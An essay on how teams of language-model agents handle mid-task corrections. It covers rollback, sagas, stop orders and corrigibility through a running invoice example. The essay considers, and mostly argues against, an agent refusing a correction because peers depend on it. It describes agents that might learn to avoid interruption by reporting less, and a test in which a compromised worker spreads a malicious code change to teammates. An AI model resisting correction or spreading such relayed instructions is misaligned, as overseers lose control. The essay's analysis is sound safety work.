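Suppose A is running a script that converts 10,000 stored invoices from dollars to cents by multiplying each amount by 100. The human stops it after 4,000. Some amounts are now in cents and the rest are still in dollars, and nothing in the field shows which. If A later runs the script again from the beginning, it multiplies the first 4,000 amounts a second time. An invoice for $19.99 then holds 199900 cents, or $1,999.00.

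A can avoid this by having the database treat the conversion as a single change, so that an interrupted script leaves every amount as it was. If that isn't possible, letting the script finish is usually safer. The harness can stop a test run immediately if the run only reads data.

But waiting can do more damage than stopping. If C's current command sends one wrong bill a second, a 10-minute wait means 600 wrong bills. The harness should stop that command at once, even if stopping leaves an incomplete record of who has received a bill.

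For commands in between, a deadline is a reasonable compromise. Red Hat's *Graceful Shutdown and Quiescing for Transactions*, a feature request for the application server WildFly, describes a server that refuses new requests and finishes the ones in progress, but shuts down immediately when a time limit expires. A harness could do the same with A's commands. A one-minute limit would have cut off at most about one in twenty of the responses that Qi and colleagues saw finish while a message was waiting. The limit shouldn't apply to A's conversion script, because the script would again stop halfway.

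A different kind of model could read the correction without stopping. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, point out that a chat model can only read, think or act at any one time, so it can't take in new information while writing unless the user interrupts it. They trained models to handle several streams of text in parallel, such as the user's words, the model's reasoning and its answer. At each step, the model reads the next word fragment from every input stream and writes one to every output stream. Each new fragment can depend on anything in any stream from earlier steps.

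In one of the researchers' examples, a user describes mixing bleach with a cleaner that contains ammonia, and the model interrupts to tell the user to stop and leave the room. An ordinary chat model would wait for the end of the message. Conversations like this are scarce, so they had language models rewrite ordinary ones so that the assistant starts to answer after only a few words. Another model then rejected any example in which the answer used something the user hadn't said yet. The trained models responded much sooner and largely kept their performance on tasks.

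With such a model, A could read "use cents" while it was still writing code for dollars, and change the next line. It might not do so reliably, since the models that Wu and colleagues interrupted mid-reasoning often doubted the updates they read. Reading the correction early also wouldn't stop a command that A had already started. A or the harness would have to stop the conversion script separately, after checking whether stopping it halfway would leave some invoices in dollars and others in cents.

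## What can be undone after peers have acted?

If A's conversion script stops halfway and A has kept a copy of the old file, A can restore the copy and start again. That repairs everything only if nobody else has yet used the new amounts.

What A can repair depends on the kind of effect each action had. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | Invoice example | If a correction makes it wrong |
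|---|---|---|
| Harmless to repeat | B reads an invoice | B has nothing to undo, but should read it again |
| Exactly reversible | C saves a draft email | C deletes the draft |
| Open to compensation | C emails a bill for $1,999.00 | C sends a correction |
| Irreversible | A deletes the only copies of the signed orders | Nobody can bring them back |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. They also require that the action change nothing in the outside world, which is a separate property. For example, setting "amount" to 1999 is harmless to repeat but still changes the data. A's half-finished script was a problem because it multiplied "amount" by 100, which changes the result each time it is repeated. A could safely rerun a script that sets each amount to 100 times the price on the signed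 order.

An effect can also change class when a peer reads it. A can delete its message about dollars until B opens it. After that, the message is in B's context window and perhaps in B's code, so A can only send a second message. A harness that gives "send a message" or "edit a file" a fixed label will therefore overstate how easily an action can be undone once other agents have built on it.

### A sequence of steps, each with a way back

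Databases usually treat a group of changes as one transaction, which happens completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database typically locks the data until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours makes others wait for that data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, called a *saga*, in which each transaction releases its data when it finishes. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step meant to undo it. The database then guarantees that either all the steps finish, or the steps up to some point finish and their compensating steps run in reverse order.

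Suppose billing a customer is a four-step saga. The customer already owes $100, and the bill is wrong because of the mix-up with the cents. The last step fails because the bank rejects such a large payment.

| What happens | Customer's balance |
|---|---|
| Step 1: reserve invoice number 501 | $100 |
| Step 2: add the bill of $1,999.00 to the balance | $2,099 |
| Step 3: email the bill | $2,099 |
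| Meanwhile, the customer pays $60 of the old debt | $2,039 |
| Step 4: charge the customer's card (fails) | $2,039 |
| Compensation 3: email a correction | $2,039 |
| Compensation 2: subtract $1,999.00 | $40 |
| Compensation 1: mark number 501 as void | $40 |

The customer correctly ends up owing $40. Restoring the old balance of $100 would have erased the $60 payment. Similarly, Garcia-Molina and Salem say that a program cancelling an airline reservation should subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the earlier number, because other passengers may have booked since. The invoice number can't go back either, because another invoice may already have number 502. A compensation has to start from the current state, including whatever others have done in the meantime.

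The saga compensates for its own steps but not for what others did after reading the results. If a sales report run between steps 2 and 4 included the $1,999.00, the report stays wrong. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this because they are considering jobs whose steps are fairly independent, such as computing interest on one bank account after another. A's promise to B fits this model less well because B reads the promise in order to build on it. The saga would need to record that B depends on the promise, and B's work would need its own compensations.

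When a step of a saga finishes, the database records which compensation belongs to it and the data that compensation needs. If C's harness did this for every email, C could still find out who needs a correction after the list had dropped out of its context window. Agents would also benefit from the way the design handles compensations that fail, for instance because of a bug. The programmer can supply an alternative version, or a person can repair the code while the saga waits. Other work can continue during the repair because the saga holds no locks.

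After a crash, a saga can sometimes restart from a saved point and complete its remaining steps instead of undoing the finished ones. This is less useful after a correction, because the remaining steps still follow the old instruction.

### When one rollback forces another

Instead of compensating, the harness could return each agent to a saved copy of its state. This is simple for one agent, but two agents that have been talking can drag each other back a long way. Suppose A and B each save their state right after reading a message, before they reply:

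1. B asks A which unit "amount" is in. A reads the question and saves.
2. A answers "dollars". B reads the answer and saves.
3. B asks whether to round. A reads the question and saves.
4. A answers "no". B reads the answer and saves.

Now A has to withdraw its last answer, one word about rounding, so it returns to its save from step 3. B's latest save still contains that answer, so B returns to its save from step 2. But this also undoes B's question about rounding, which A's step 3 save contains, so A has to go back to step 1. That undoes A's answer "dollars", so B has to return to the beginning, and A follows. Both agents lose all their work. Engineers call this chain of rollbacks the *domino effect*.

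Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a shorter chain, a *cascading rollback*, in sagas with parallel processes. One process saves its state, completes a step and starts a second process, which later saves its own state. After a crash, the first process has to restart from its saved state, which predates that step. The second process's save is useless because it builds on a step that the system is about to compensate for.

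One remedy is for the processes to coordinate their saves. If A and B save together while no message is in transit, both can later return to that point. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, distinguishes coordinated from independent saving, and methods that use only saved states from those that also keep a log.

Language-model agents may not need such strict agreement. If B is rolled back to before it asked A about rounding, and A still has the question in its context, probably nothing bad happens. But if B still has "dollars" in its context after A has withdrawn it, a customer gets a wrong bill. A harness that could distinguish these cases could stop the chain of rollbacks early, but it would have to track what each message led to.

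### Messages that cancel messages

Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985) describes a system, designed for uses such as large simulations, that rolls back communicating processes without a domino effect. Every message has a *virtual time*, a number that follows the same rules as Lamport's logical clocks. Each process has to handle its messages in order of virtual time, but a message with an early number may arrive late. Under Jefferson's mechanism, called Time Warp, a process handles the messages it has without waiting, and rolls back if one arrives with an earlier number than a message it has already handled.

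In Jefferson's example, a process has reached virtual time 162 when a message for time 135 arrives. The process restores the last state it saved before 135 and continues from there. By then it has already sent other processes messages that may be wrong. Time Warp keeps a negative copy of every message, an *antimessage*, and now sends these copies after the originals. What happens next depends on how far the receiver has got:

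- If the receiver hasn't handled the original yet, the message and antimessage delete each other, and the receiver never notices.
- If it has, it rolls back to the time of the original, deletes the pair and sends antimessages of its own.
- If the antimessage arrives before the original, it waits and deletes the original on arrival.

A domino effect can't occur because each message must arrive at a later virtual time than it was sent. Anything the process sent after 135 therefore arrived after 135, so cancelling it can't roll another process back to before 135. Each process also keeps the messages it has received, so it can read them again after a rollback without the senders resending them. In the exchange about rounding, A could return to step 3 and still have B's question.

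To apply this to the invoices, the harness would have to assign the human's correction a virtual time. Suppose A promised dollars at time 20 and has reached time 50. If the harness assigns the correction time 50, A's earlier data stays in dollars and no agent rolls back. If it assigns time 10, as though the human had wanted cents all along, A rolls back to time 10 and an antimessage cancels the promise. The harness then cuts B's conversation back to before the promise, and further antimessages cancel B's totals. "Store money as whole cents" could mean from now on or from the start, so somebody may have to ask the human.

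Time Warp assumes that a process computes the same result each time from the same input. A language model may produce different results, so B could write quite different code after a rollback, even in places the correction didn't affect. The firm has also paid for the tokens used in any work its agents discard, whereas Jefferson argues that discarded work in Time Warp isn't really a loss, since a process that had waited would have done nothing in that time.

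### Why C's emails have to wait

An antimessage cannot delete an email from a customer's inbox, so Time Warp delays outside effects until no rollback can reach them. It finds this point by taking the lowest value among the virtual clocks of all processes and the sending times of all unhandled messages. Jefferson calls this minimum *global virtual time* and proves that it never decreases, so an event is final once the minimum has passed it. Course slides by Fujimoto apply this rule to input and output, which the system may perform once their virtual time is below the minimum.

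Suppose the clocks of A, B, C and D read 50, 42, 60 and 47, and B hasn't yet handled a message that A sent at 38. Global virtual time is then 38. C may send an email with virtual time 30 but has to hold one with virtual time 55. If D's clock read only 12, C would have to hold both emails, even though the login page has nothing to do with bills.

But the human doesn't have a virtual clock. A correction numbered 10 can arrive when global virtual time is already 38 and C has sent its email from time 30. Time Warp's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it applies only to messages from processes inside the system. The harness could treat the human as one more process, whose clock advances when the human approves a batch of bills as final. C's emails would then be safe from later corrections, but C would have to wait for the approval before sending them.

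In later course slides, Jefferson (2014) mentions simpler versions that also hold back messages between agents until they can no longer change, which removes the need for antimessages. Under that rule, A couldn't have told B about dollars until the promise was final, so B would have had to start later.

### Going back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues ask how far back a single agent should go when a user changes the request. They separate the agent's conversation, which the harness can always cut back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. The cost of adapting is then

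cost of compensation + cost of discarded work.

The Revision Absorber is a program that finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. It checks only actions that can be compensated for or are irreversible, asking a language model about each in turn. The agent then returns to the point just before the conflicting action, reverses or compensates for everything done since that point, and makes a new plan.

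For example, an agent spends eight steps on research and drafts, emails a proposal in step 9 and writes three more drafts. The user then issues a correction that makes the proposal wrong. Suppose each discarded step carries a penalty of 1, a correcting email carries a penalty of 5 and reversing a draft carries none. Going back to just after step 8 discards four steps, for a total penalty of 5 + 4 = 9. Starting again discards all twelve, for a total of 5 + 12 = 17.

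Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule gives the lowest cost if three assumptions hold:

1. Work up to a given point is compatible with the new request exactly when all its compensable and irreversible actions are still valid.
2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

Under the first assumption, the agent can't keep the conflicting action, so it has to return to a point before it. Under the other two, no earlier point is better than the last one before the action. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request from any point, and the program has to fall back on a special procedure.

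The experiments tested the rule on planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report, using simulated tools. The correction was written to contradict the first action that was irreversible or could be compensated for, and it came right after that action. DeepSeek-V3 acted as the agent, and a separate copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Finished steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
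|---|---|---|---|
| Had the corrected request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Read the correction and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignored the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded far fewer steps, but keeping the old work didn't reduce total token use, which was 17 per cent higher. The timing of the corrections also favours the Absorber, because an agent corrected immediately after the conflicting step has almost nothing to discard. In a simulation without a real language model, when corrections came after every conflicting step, the Absorber discarded 2.10 steps and a restart discarded 7.67. The difference is still clear, but much smaller than in the table.

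The Absorber helped less with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, where it scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the correction. Zhai and colleagues' own figures put the methods in a different order on this model, although they write that the order stayed the same. For additions, DeepSeek-V3 did just as well by reading the correction and carrying on (3.63) as with the Absorber (3.60).

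### A wrong file that the rule doesn't check

The first assumption fails in an ordinary case. Suppose A writes the amounts to a file in dollars and then emails the staff a launch date. Then the human asks for cents. The file now conflicts with the correction, but the Absorber doesn't check it because file edits are reversible. It checks the email, finds that the launch date is still right, and keeps everything. A may still fix the file when it makes its new plan, but the rollback doesn't ensure this.

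The theorem still holds here, because it assumes that reversible actions can't make earlier work incompatible. But that assumption excludes A's main problem, since nearly everything a coding agent does before it publishes is a reversible file edit. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this. When all the available tools were harmless or reversible, the Absorber scored 3.70, the same as carrying on, while a full restart scored 3.93, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance. The obvious fix is to check reversible actions as well, which requires more calls to the language model.

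Branching work causes a different problem. Take the team's actions in the order they happened:

1. A promises B dollars.
2. D emails the staff a link to the test login page.
3. B reports its first totals to C.
4. D invites the staff to try the page on Friday.

The correction conflicts with the first action, so the rule discards all four, and D has to withdraw an email and an invitation that were fine. If discarding and compensating each carry a penalty of 1 per action, the total is 8. Undoing only A's promise and B's totals would bring it down to 4. The theorem does not cover this option because it compares only points in a single sequence of actions, where keeping D's first email means keeping A's promise too. If A applies the rule only to its own actions, D's email and invitation stand, but B's totals are not undone.

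Tracing dependencies, as REVISE does, avoids both errors. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to repairing an agent's memory, and does not count a step as contaminated just because it came later. In 150 test cases where an agent had acted on a faulty memory, the method produced the right answer 85.3 per cent of the time. A language model that judged for itself what to repair did so 77.3 per cent of the time and needed more calls. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the original failure came back in 26.6 per cent of cases with the selective method and 12.1 per cent with the language model, because repairing less work leaves more chances to miss something.

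### Sagas for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensation and records which operations depend on which. If a flight booking fails, for instance, the system uses these records to cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on it. It stores the agents' actions outside their context windows and uses separate agents with very short contexts to check plans for errors.

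The paper overstates the guarantee when it describes the outcome as either a completed job or a compensated return to the original state. Compensation doesn't always restore that state, since a traveller who cancels a booking may have to pay a fee. Garcia-Molina and Salem were careful not to promise that it would.

Chang and Geng tested planning on four problems, using four models from 2024 and 2025, without making real bookings. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. Pat has already collected two guests at the airport and left at 12:50. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat sets out for the airport at 1:05, as if the first trip had never happened. A could make the same mistake by planning its switch to cents as if it had never promised B anything. SagaLLM's permanent record of finished actions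 is a sensible protection against this.

It is hard to judge how well the system works because the paper shows example schedules but no success rates. One model, o1, also found a workable plan after the accident without SagaLLM. Chang and Geng fairly criticize that plan because it leaves open whether Pat had already passed the accident, but everyone in it arrives in time for the photos.

Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27 included one. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it required. The true share is unlikely to be much higher, because the survey deliberately searched for work on rollback, although it didn't cover the whole field. Wang and colleagues published their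 memory-repair method later that year and reported both figures. The method can't undo irreversible outside effects, so a tool that emails customers would still need its own compensating action.

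## May the agent refuse a correction because peers depend on the old instruction?

Suppose B has finished its totals in dollars and C has already sent a hundred correct bills when the human tells A to put cents in "amount" today. Undoing this would take a lot of work, so A might refuse because too much already depends on the amounts being in dollars, but it has four other options.

A can comply at once, because the human may know something A doesn't, such as that B already expects cents. People would also soon stop using an agent that argued about every instruction.

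A can comply and tell the human what the change will disrupt: "I'm switching to cents. B's totals still assume dollars, so C should hold its bills until B has changed its code." The human can't see what A has promised, so they may have no other way to learn about the problem. The report takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with the human.

A can ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. It writes and tests the version with cents, then asks before releasing it to a running billing system. A ten-minute wait is acceptable if the alternative is sending bills that nobody can recall. This works only if such questions are rare, because a human who gets twenty a day will start approving them without reading them.

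A can also pass the conflict to someone with authority over both sides. If one manager has told A to supply cents and another has told B to require dollars, A has no basis for choosing. If it guessed, it would be deciding for two managers who may not know that their instructions conflict.

The best argument for refusing is that a promise is only useful if it still holds after someone changes their mind. If any later instruction could cancel A's commitments, B would be foolish to write code before A had finished, and the team would lose the benefit of working in parallel.

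If dependents could block a correction, an agent would become harder to correct with every promise it made, and the errors that the most peers had built on would be the hardest to fix. Agent A may also have made its promise without asking the human, who never agreed to give up any authority. Agent B, which relies on the promise, mostly needs notice and time to adapt, and A can often arrange both without disobeying the human.

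If A does refuse, it should release neither cents nor dollars. B's code will then stop for lack of data, and somebody will notice. If A kept publishing dollars, it would be acting on an instruction the human has withdrawn.

### Who can let A off its promise

Whether A may refuse depends on whose task the promise served. Suppose one human directs all four agents. A promised dollars only to carry out that person's job, so that person can release A from the promise. In Singh's scheme, A can't release itself. The human also bears the loss of B's work, the tokens and the delay, so A can't refuse on B's behalf. But A does have to warn the human of these losses and tell B about the change.

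But a bill for $1,999.00 harms the customers, and the human can't waive that harm for them. If the human insisted on sending bills that A knew were wrong, A could refuse for the customers' sake, regardless of what it had promised B.

Now suppose B works for an outside accounting firm. Only the firm can release A from its promise to B. A's human can still tell A to break the promise, much as an employer can cancel a delivery that an employee has promised a customer. The customer then has a complaint against the employer, but the employee doesn't have to make the delivery.

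A should tell its human that the accounting firm relies on dollars and hasn't agreed to a change. It can suggest keeping the old field for that firm or giving it notice. If the human still wants cents today, A can make the switch openly. But A may refuse an instruction to hide the switch from B, or to tell B that the amounts are still in dollars, because that would exploit the accounting firm's trust in A.

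The case is less clear if nobody authorized A to make promises to outside firms. The accounting firm has then relied in good faith on a promise the billing firm never agreed to, and the two principals have to sort it out themselves, since there may be nobody above them both. ParallACT's tasks also come from separate principals, but every pair of tasks has a solution that satisfies both, so Mediratta and colleagues' results don't show what agents do when only one principal can get what it wants.

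### When the human says stop

Immediate obedience matters more for an order to stop than for other corrections. The human may have seen a wrong bill and have no time to explain. If A first asks for confirmation or waits for B to get ready, it keeps doing what the human wants to end. Obeying a mistaken stop order usually just delays the work, because the human can tell A to resume, but ignoring a justified one can do permanent damage.

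A must still stop when ordered to, even if B depends on it. B may be left waiting for data that never comes, but the harness can notify B that A has stopped, so A needn't do anything after the order. The harness may still have to let a command such as the invoice conversion script finish, but that doesn't justify A starting the next one.

If A's human directs only A, that person's order to stop applies to A and leaves B running. B's principal loses A's data but has no right to keep A working. A firm that can't tolerate the risk of losing that data needs a second supplier.

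*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the conditions Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for an agent that accepts shutdown. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button, and must not try to get the button pressed. Any agents it creates must meet the same conditions, so a subagent that A has launched in the background has to accept the stop order too. The third condition would bar A from provoking a stop order to get out of a promise it can't keep.

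### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no newer one up to 24 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the October version in detail with the August one. Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

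| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Which instruction wins? | The one with the higher level of authority: Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline | Generally Anthropic's, then the operator's (the business using Claude), then the user's, with exceptions that protect users |
| What authority does another agent's message have? | Usually none, though tool outputs can have implicit authority if that fits the user's intent | It is information, unless that agent is acting as Claude's operator or user |
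| How may the model object? | Through legitimate channels | By raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for authorisation or declining, but not by deception or sabotage |
| What if someone with authority says stop? | It complies | It complies, and may say that it disagrees |

These are aims. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released don't yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the October 2025 change that the entry on tool outputs comes from. The implicit authority also depends on avoiding unintended side effects. Mowshowitz found that the new version left the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

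According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If the accounting firm's request and the billing firm's correction both come from users, they rank equally, so the ranking can't settle the conflict. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to an answer because it allows an operator to give users authority over different matters, such as one over a project's design and another over its budget. A harness could record who decides the format of "amount" in the same way.

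The October version of the Spec adds a Root-level section on human oversight, which no instruction in a conversation can override. As 日本時事新聞 reports, GPT has to cooperate when people with authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and it has to follow instructions to pause or abort a task. It may not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction, even indirectly. The stated reason is that GPT's judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. Under these rules, A couldn't refuse a stop order for B's sake. It also couldn't ask B to finish the job, because according to Mowshowitz, the new version bars GPT from using delegation to get around a restriction.

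An ordinary change of task, such as the switch to cents, is closer to what the rule on side effects covers. GPT needs explicit and specific permission before it causes a side effect that burdens the user far more than the request implies, or that harms others more than social norms allow. Releasing amounts in cents while B expects dollars could do both, so A should first describe the effect on B to its user and wait for approval. If B works for the accounting firm, though, A's user gives the permission but the accounting firm bears the loss.

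This rule was at the Root level until October and is now at the User level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little difference in practice because users could already authorise side effects.

One of the Spec's examples resembles a correction that contradicts an earlier instruction. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it immediately and flatly refusing are both violations. In the approved response, GPT asks whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little. Similarly, if the human told the team yesterday never to change "amount" and tells A today to put cents in it, A could ask whether the human means to lift yesterday's rule.

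Anthropic puts more weight on the timing of an objection. Its constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand instead of stopping halfway through. Claude should avoid needless waiting in long autonomous tasks, but pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the time just before a destructive action. A should therefore point out B's dependence on the old instruction when the correction arrives, before converting half of the invoices.

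### Agents that don't learn to avoid interruption

Training can also give an agent a reason to avoid corrections, whatever its written rules are. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in agents that learn from rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside for a higher reward. When it rains, a human has to switch the robot off and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors because trips outside often end in an interruption.

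Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common rules both estimate how much reward an action leads to, and they move each estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the *best* next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action *actually taken*)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As an invented example with γ = 1, suppose fetching a box is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, and the human cuts short half the trips, which are then worth 0. Sarsa includes the forced returns, so it values going outside at 5 on average and the robot stays inside. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken next, so it still values going outside at 10.

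Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning the agent eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the human can't interrupt so often that some actions never get tried.

In this model the human takes over the robot's controls, and the robot has no chance to refuse. A instead gets a message and has to decide whether to follow it. The theorem therefore covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, but not whether it will obey. It also doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers usually train them on what actually happened in each run, which in this respect is more like Sarsa. If a correction made it harder to finish a task and earn the reward, a language model might learn to attract fewer corrections,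 for instance by reporting less.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the question to several learners in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can learn from interruptions to other agents. If the human keeps correcting A, then B's totals keep failing, and B may learn to avoid relying on A even though nobody has interrupted B.

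Their definition requires that interruptions leave the agents enough freedom to keep exploring, and that what an agent learns from a given experience not depend on how likely interruptions are. They found conditions under which this holds for agents that can observe one another's actions. Those conditions aren't enough for agents that see only their own actions, because such an agent can't tell whether its partner chose an action or a human forced it. The remedy is to signal each interruption to all the agents, which then leave those steps out of their learning.

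If the invoice team uses this remedy and B ignores every step in which a human corrected A, B won't learn to avoid A, but it also won't learn how to adapt when A's data changes. The training runs described in *Apodex 1.1* instead include corrections so that the model learns to handle them.

### Why an uncertain agent should let itself be stopped

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an agent free to resist would leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot considers an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always allows the action when U is positive and otherwise presses the switch, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot could get by deciding alone.

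Suppose A is about to release the data in cents. There is a 60 per cent chance that B is ready, in which case the release is worth 50. Otherwise, the release produces wrong bills and is worth −40. Releasing without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 on average. If the human knows whether B is ready, asking first is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, because the human prevents the bad release.

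But the human may not know about B. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth

0.6 × 50 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 40 × *e* = 30 − 46*e*.

With *e* at 0.4, asking is worth 11.6, less than A gets by going ahead alone. If A tells the human that B's code still reads dollars and *e* falls to 0.1, asking is worth 25.4. When the human is ill-informed, A does best in this model by giving them the information that it has and they lack.

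The result also assumes that A wants exactly what the human wants, that its probabilities are sound and that asking has no downside. An agent that is wrongly certain expects to gain nothing by deferring. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' mistakes in specifying what such an agent may value can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. That is a good reason to make obedience to stop orders a fixed rule, as OpenAI does, instead of leaving it to the agent's calculation. The game also has only one human, so if the accounting firm would lose 100 from the release, U includes that loss only if A's human cares about it.

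### "The user changed the requirement"

All of this assumes that the correction comes from the human. A can usually tell, because the harness marks what the human typed. B has only A's report, and A may have misread the instruction or opened a file where an attacker planted a false one. Even when A is honest, its message that "the user changed the requirement" is still a message from a peer, not from the user. Under Anthropic's constitution, an approval relayed by an agent without the authority to give it is only a report that somebody approved, and passing it along can't add to its authority.

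B can act on some of what A writes. For example, "For a price of $19.99, 'amount' will hold 1999" describes A's own data, and B can test it on a sample. Adapting to it is part of B's existing job of computing correct totals. But "The user wants you to send the customer list to this address" would give B a new task, and only the user can assign one. Before acting on a message like that, B should see the human's own words, with a record from the harness of who typed them and in which session. A digital signature would help to show that the words are genuine, but not that this person has authority over B.

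A relayed order to stop deserves more trust than a relayed order to act, because C can hold its emails while it checks, and a false alarm only delays them. An attacker could abuse this by sending repeated false alarms, so C shouldn't wait indefinitely for an answer that the harness could get from the human.

Xue and colleagues tested how easily a false requirement spreads through a team. They built 20 attacks in which one compromised worker had instructions to pass a malicious code change to its teammates. Each attack presented the change as necessary for the modules to be compatible, which is also how an honest notice about cents would look. The workers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and communicated through either free messages or AECP's structured records. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an outcome if it occurred at least once.

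| Result | Free messages | AECP |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction reached another worker | 19 of 20 cases | 0 of 20 |
| Another worker put the change into its code | 8 of 20 cases | 0 of 20 |

The rate per run with free messages may have been lower, because one success in three runs was enough to count. AECP's workers can't send messages, so its zeros follow almost directly from its design.

Xue and colleagues point out that a worker could also write the instruction into a structured record or the shared code. They didn't test this, and they warn against treating AECP as a defence against it. The risk is plausible because the harness passes on a worker's findings even when they come without a test, so a false requirement could reach B with only a label marking it as unchecked.

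## Can work be divided so that a correction reaches fewer agents?

A false requirement can spread through a team because agents rely on what their peers tell them. If B had never needed to know the unit of money, nobody would have had to tell B about the switch to cents, and B could have ignored any message about it, true or false.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, described how to divide a program so that knowledge of a design decision stays in one place. A module is a responsibility that somebody takes on, so it could be one agent's job. Parnas's example is a program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would write separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines. All of these modules depend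 on how the lines are laid out in memory, so they all have to change if somebody decides to pack the characters differently.

Parnas's alternative confines the layout to a single storage module. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 7, and the call works the same way however the lines are stored. A new layout then affects only the storage module. Parnas calls this *information hiding*, and recommends first listing difficult design decisions and those likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the rest.

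### An invoice team that doesn't know about cents

The invoice team divides its work by the steps of the job, so A supplies amounts, B adds them up and C sends the result. To hide the unit, A could supply a small money component with three functions. One creates an amount from text such as "$5.00", one adds two amounts, and one prints an amount for a customer. B would then add up an invoice without handling the numbers, and C would use the component to print the total. When the human asks for cents, A changes the inside of the component, and B and C don't have to change their code. B's delivery fee also stays correct, because B created it from "$5.00" and not from a bare 5.

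Other corrections would still spread.

| Correction to A | Who has to change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Store money as whole cents | A | Only the component uses the unit |
| Get the amounts from the payment company | A, if the company's data is complete | B and C make the same requests as before |
| Allow fuel prices such as $3.499 | A, and probably B and C | Somebody has to decide when to round |
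| Accept euros as well as dollars | A, B and C | An invoice in two currencies has no single total |
| Include sales tax in the amount | A and B | B already adds the tax |

The fuel prices show how a change inside a well-designed component can still affect work outside it. Six items at $3.499 each appear on the bill as $3.50, so the customer expects to pay $21.00. But the exact total is $20.994, which prints as $20.99. B and C need a rule for rounding, even though they don't need to know that the component stores tenths of a cent.

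Hiding works only for decisions that somebody thought of in advance, and even Parnas missed one. He specified that the module that rotated the lines would supply the rotations in a fixed order. He called this a design error because it ruled out a later version that produced them already sorted.

Somebody also has to own each shared component. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. The team's version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. Of these, 69 needed a part of the core that two libraries had to call but that no agent on the team had provided.

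### A plan made before work starts

The dependencies that remain still need managing. Muku treats this as a scheduling problem and built a planner that runs before the agents start. For each job, somebody declares its *scope* (the files it will write) and the contracts it relies on. The planner then does four things:

1. It draws an arrow from each producer to its consumers, meaning from any job that will change a contract to every job that relies on that contract.
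2. It makes the first job that writes a file the file's owner. Other jobs that wanted to write there get a new assignment, and so do jobs that rely on a contract another job is changing.
3. It sets a merge order in which producers come before their consumers. If the arrows form a circle, it removes one.
4. It sorts the jobs into batches so that no two jobs in a batch write the same file. The jobs in a batch can run at the same time.

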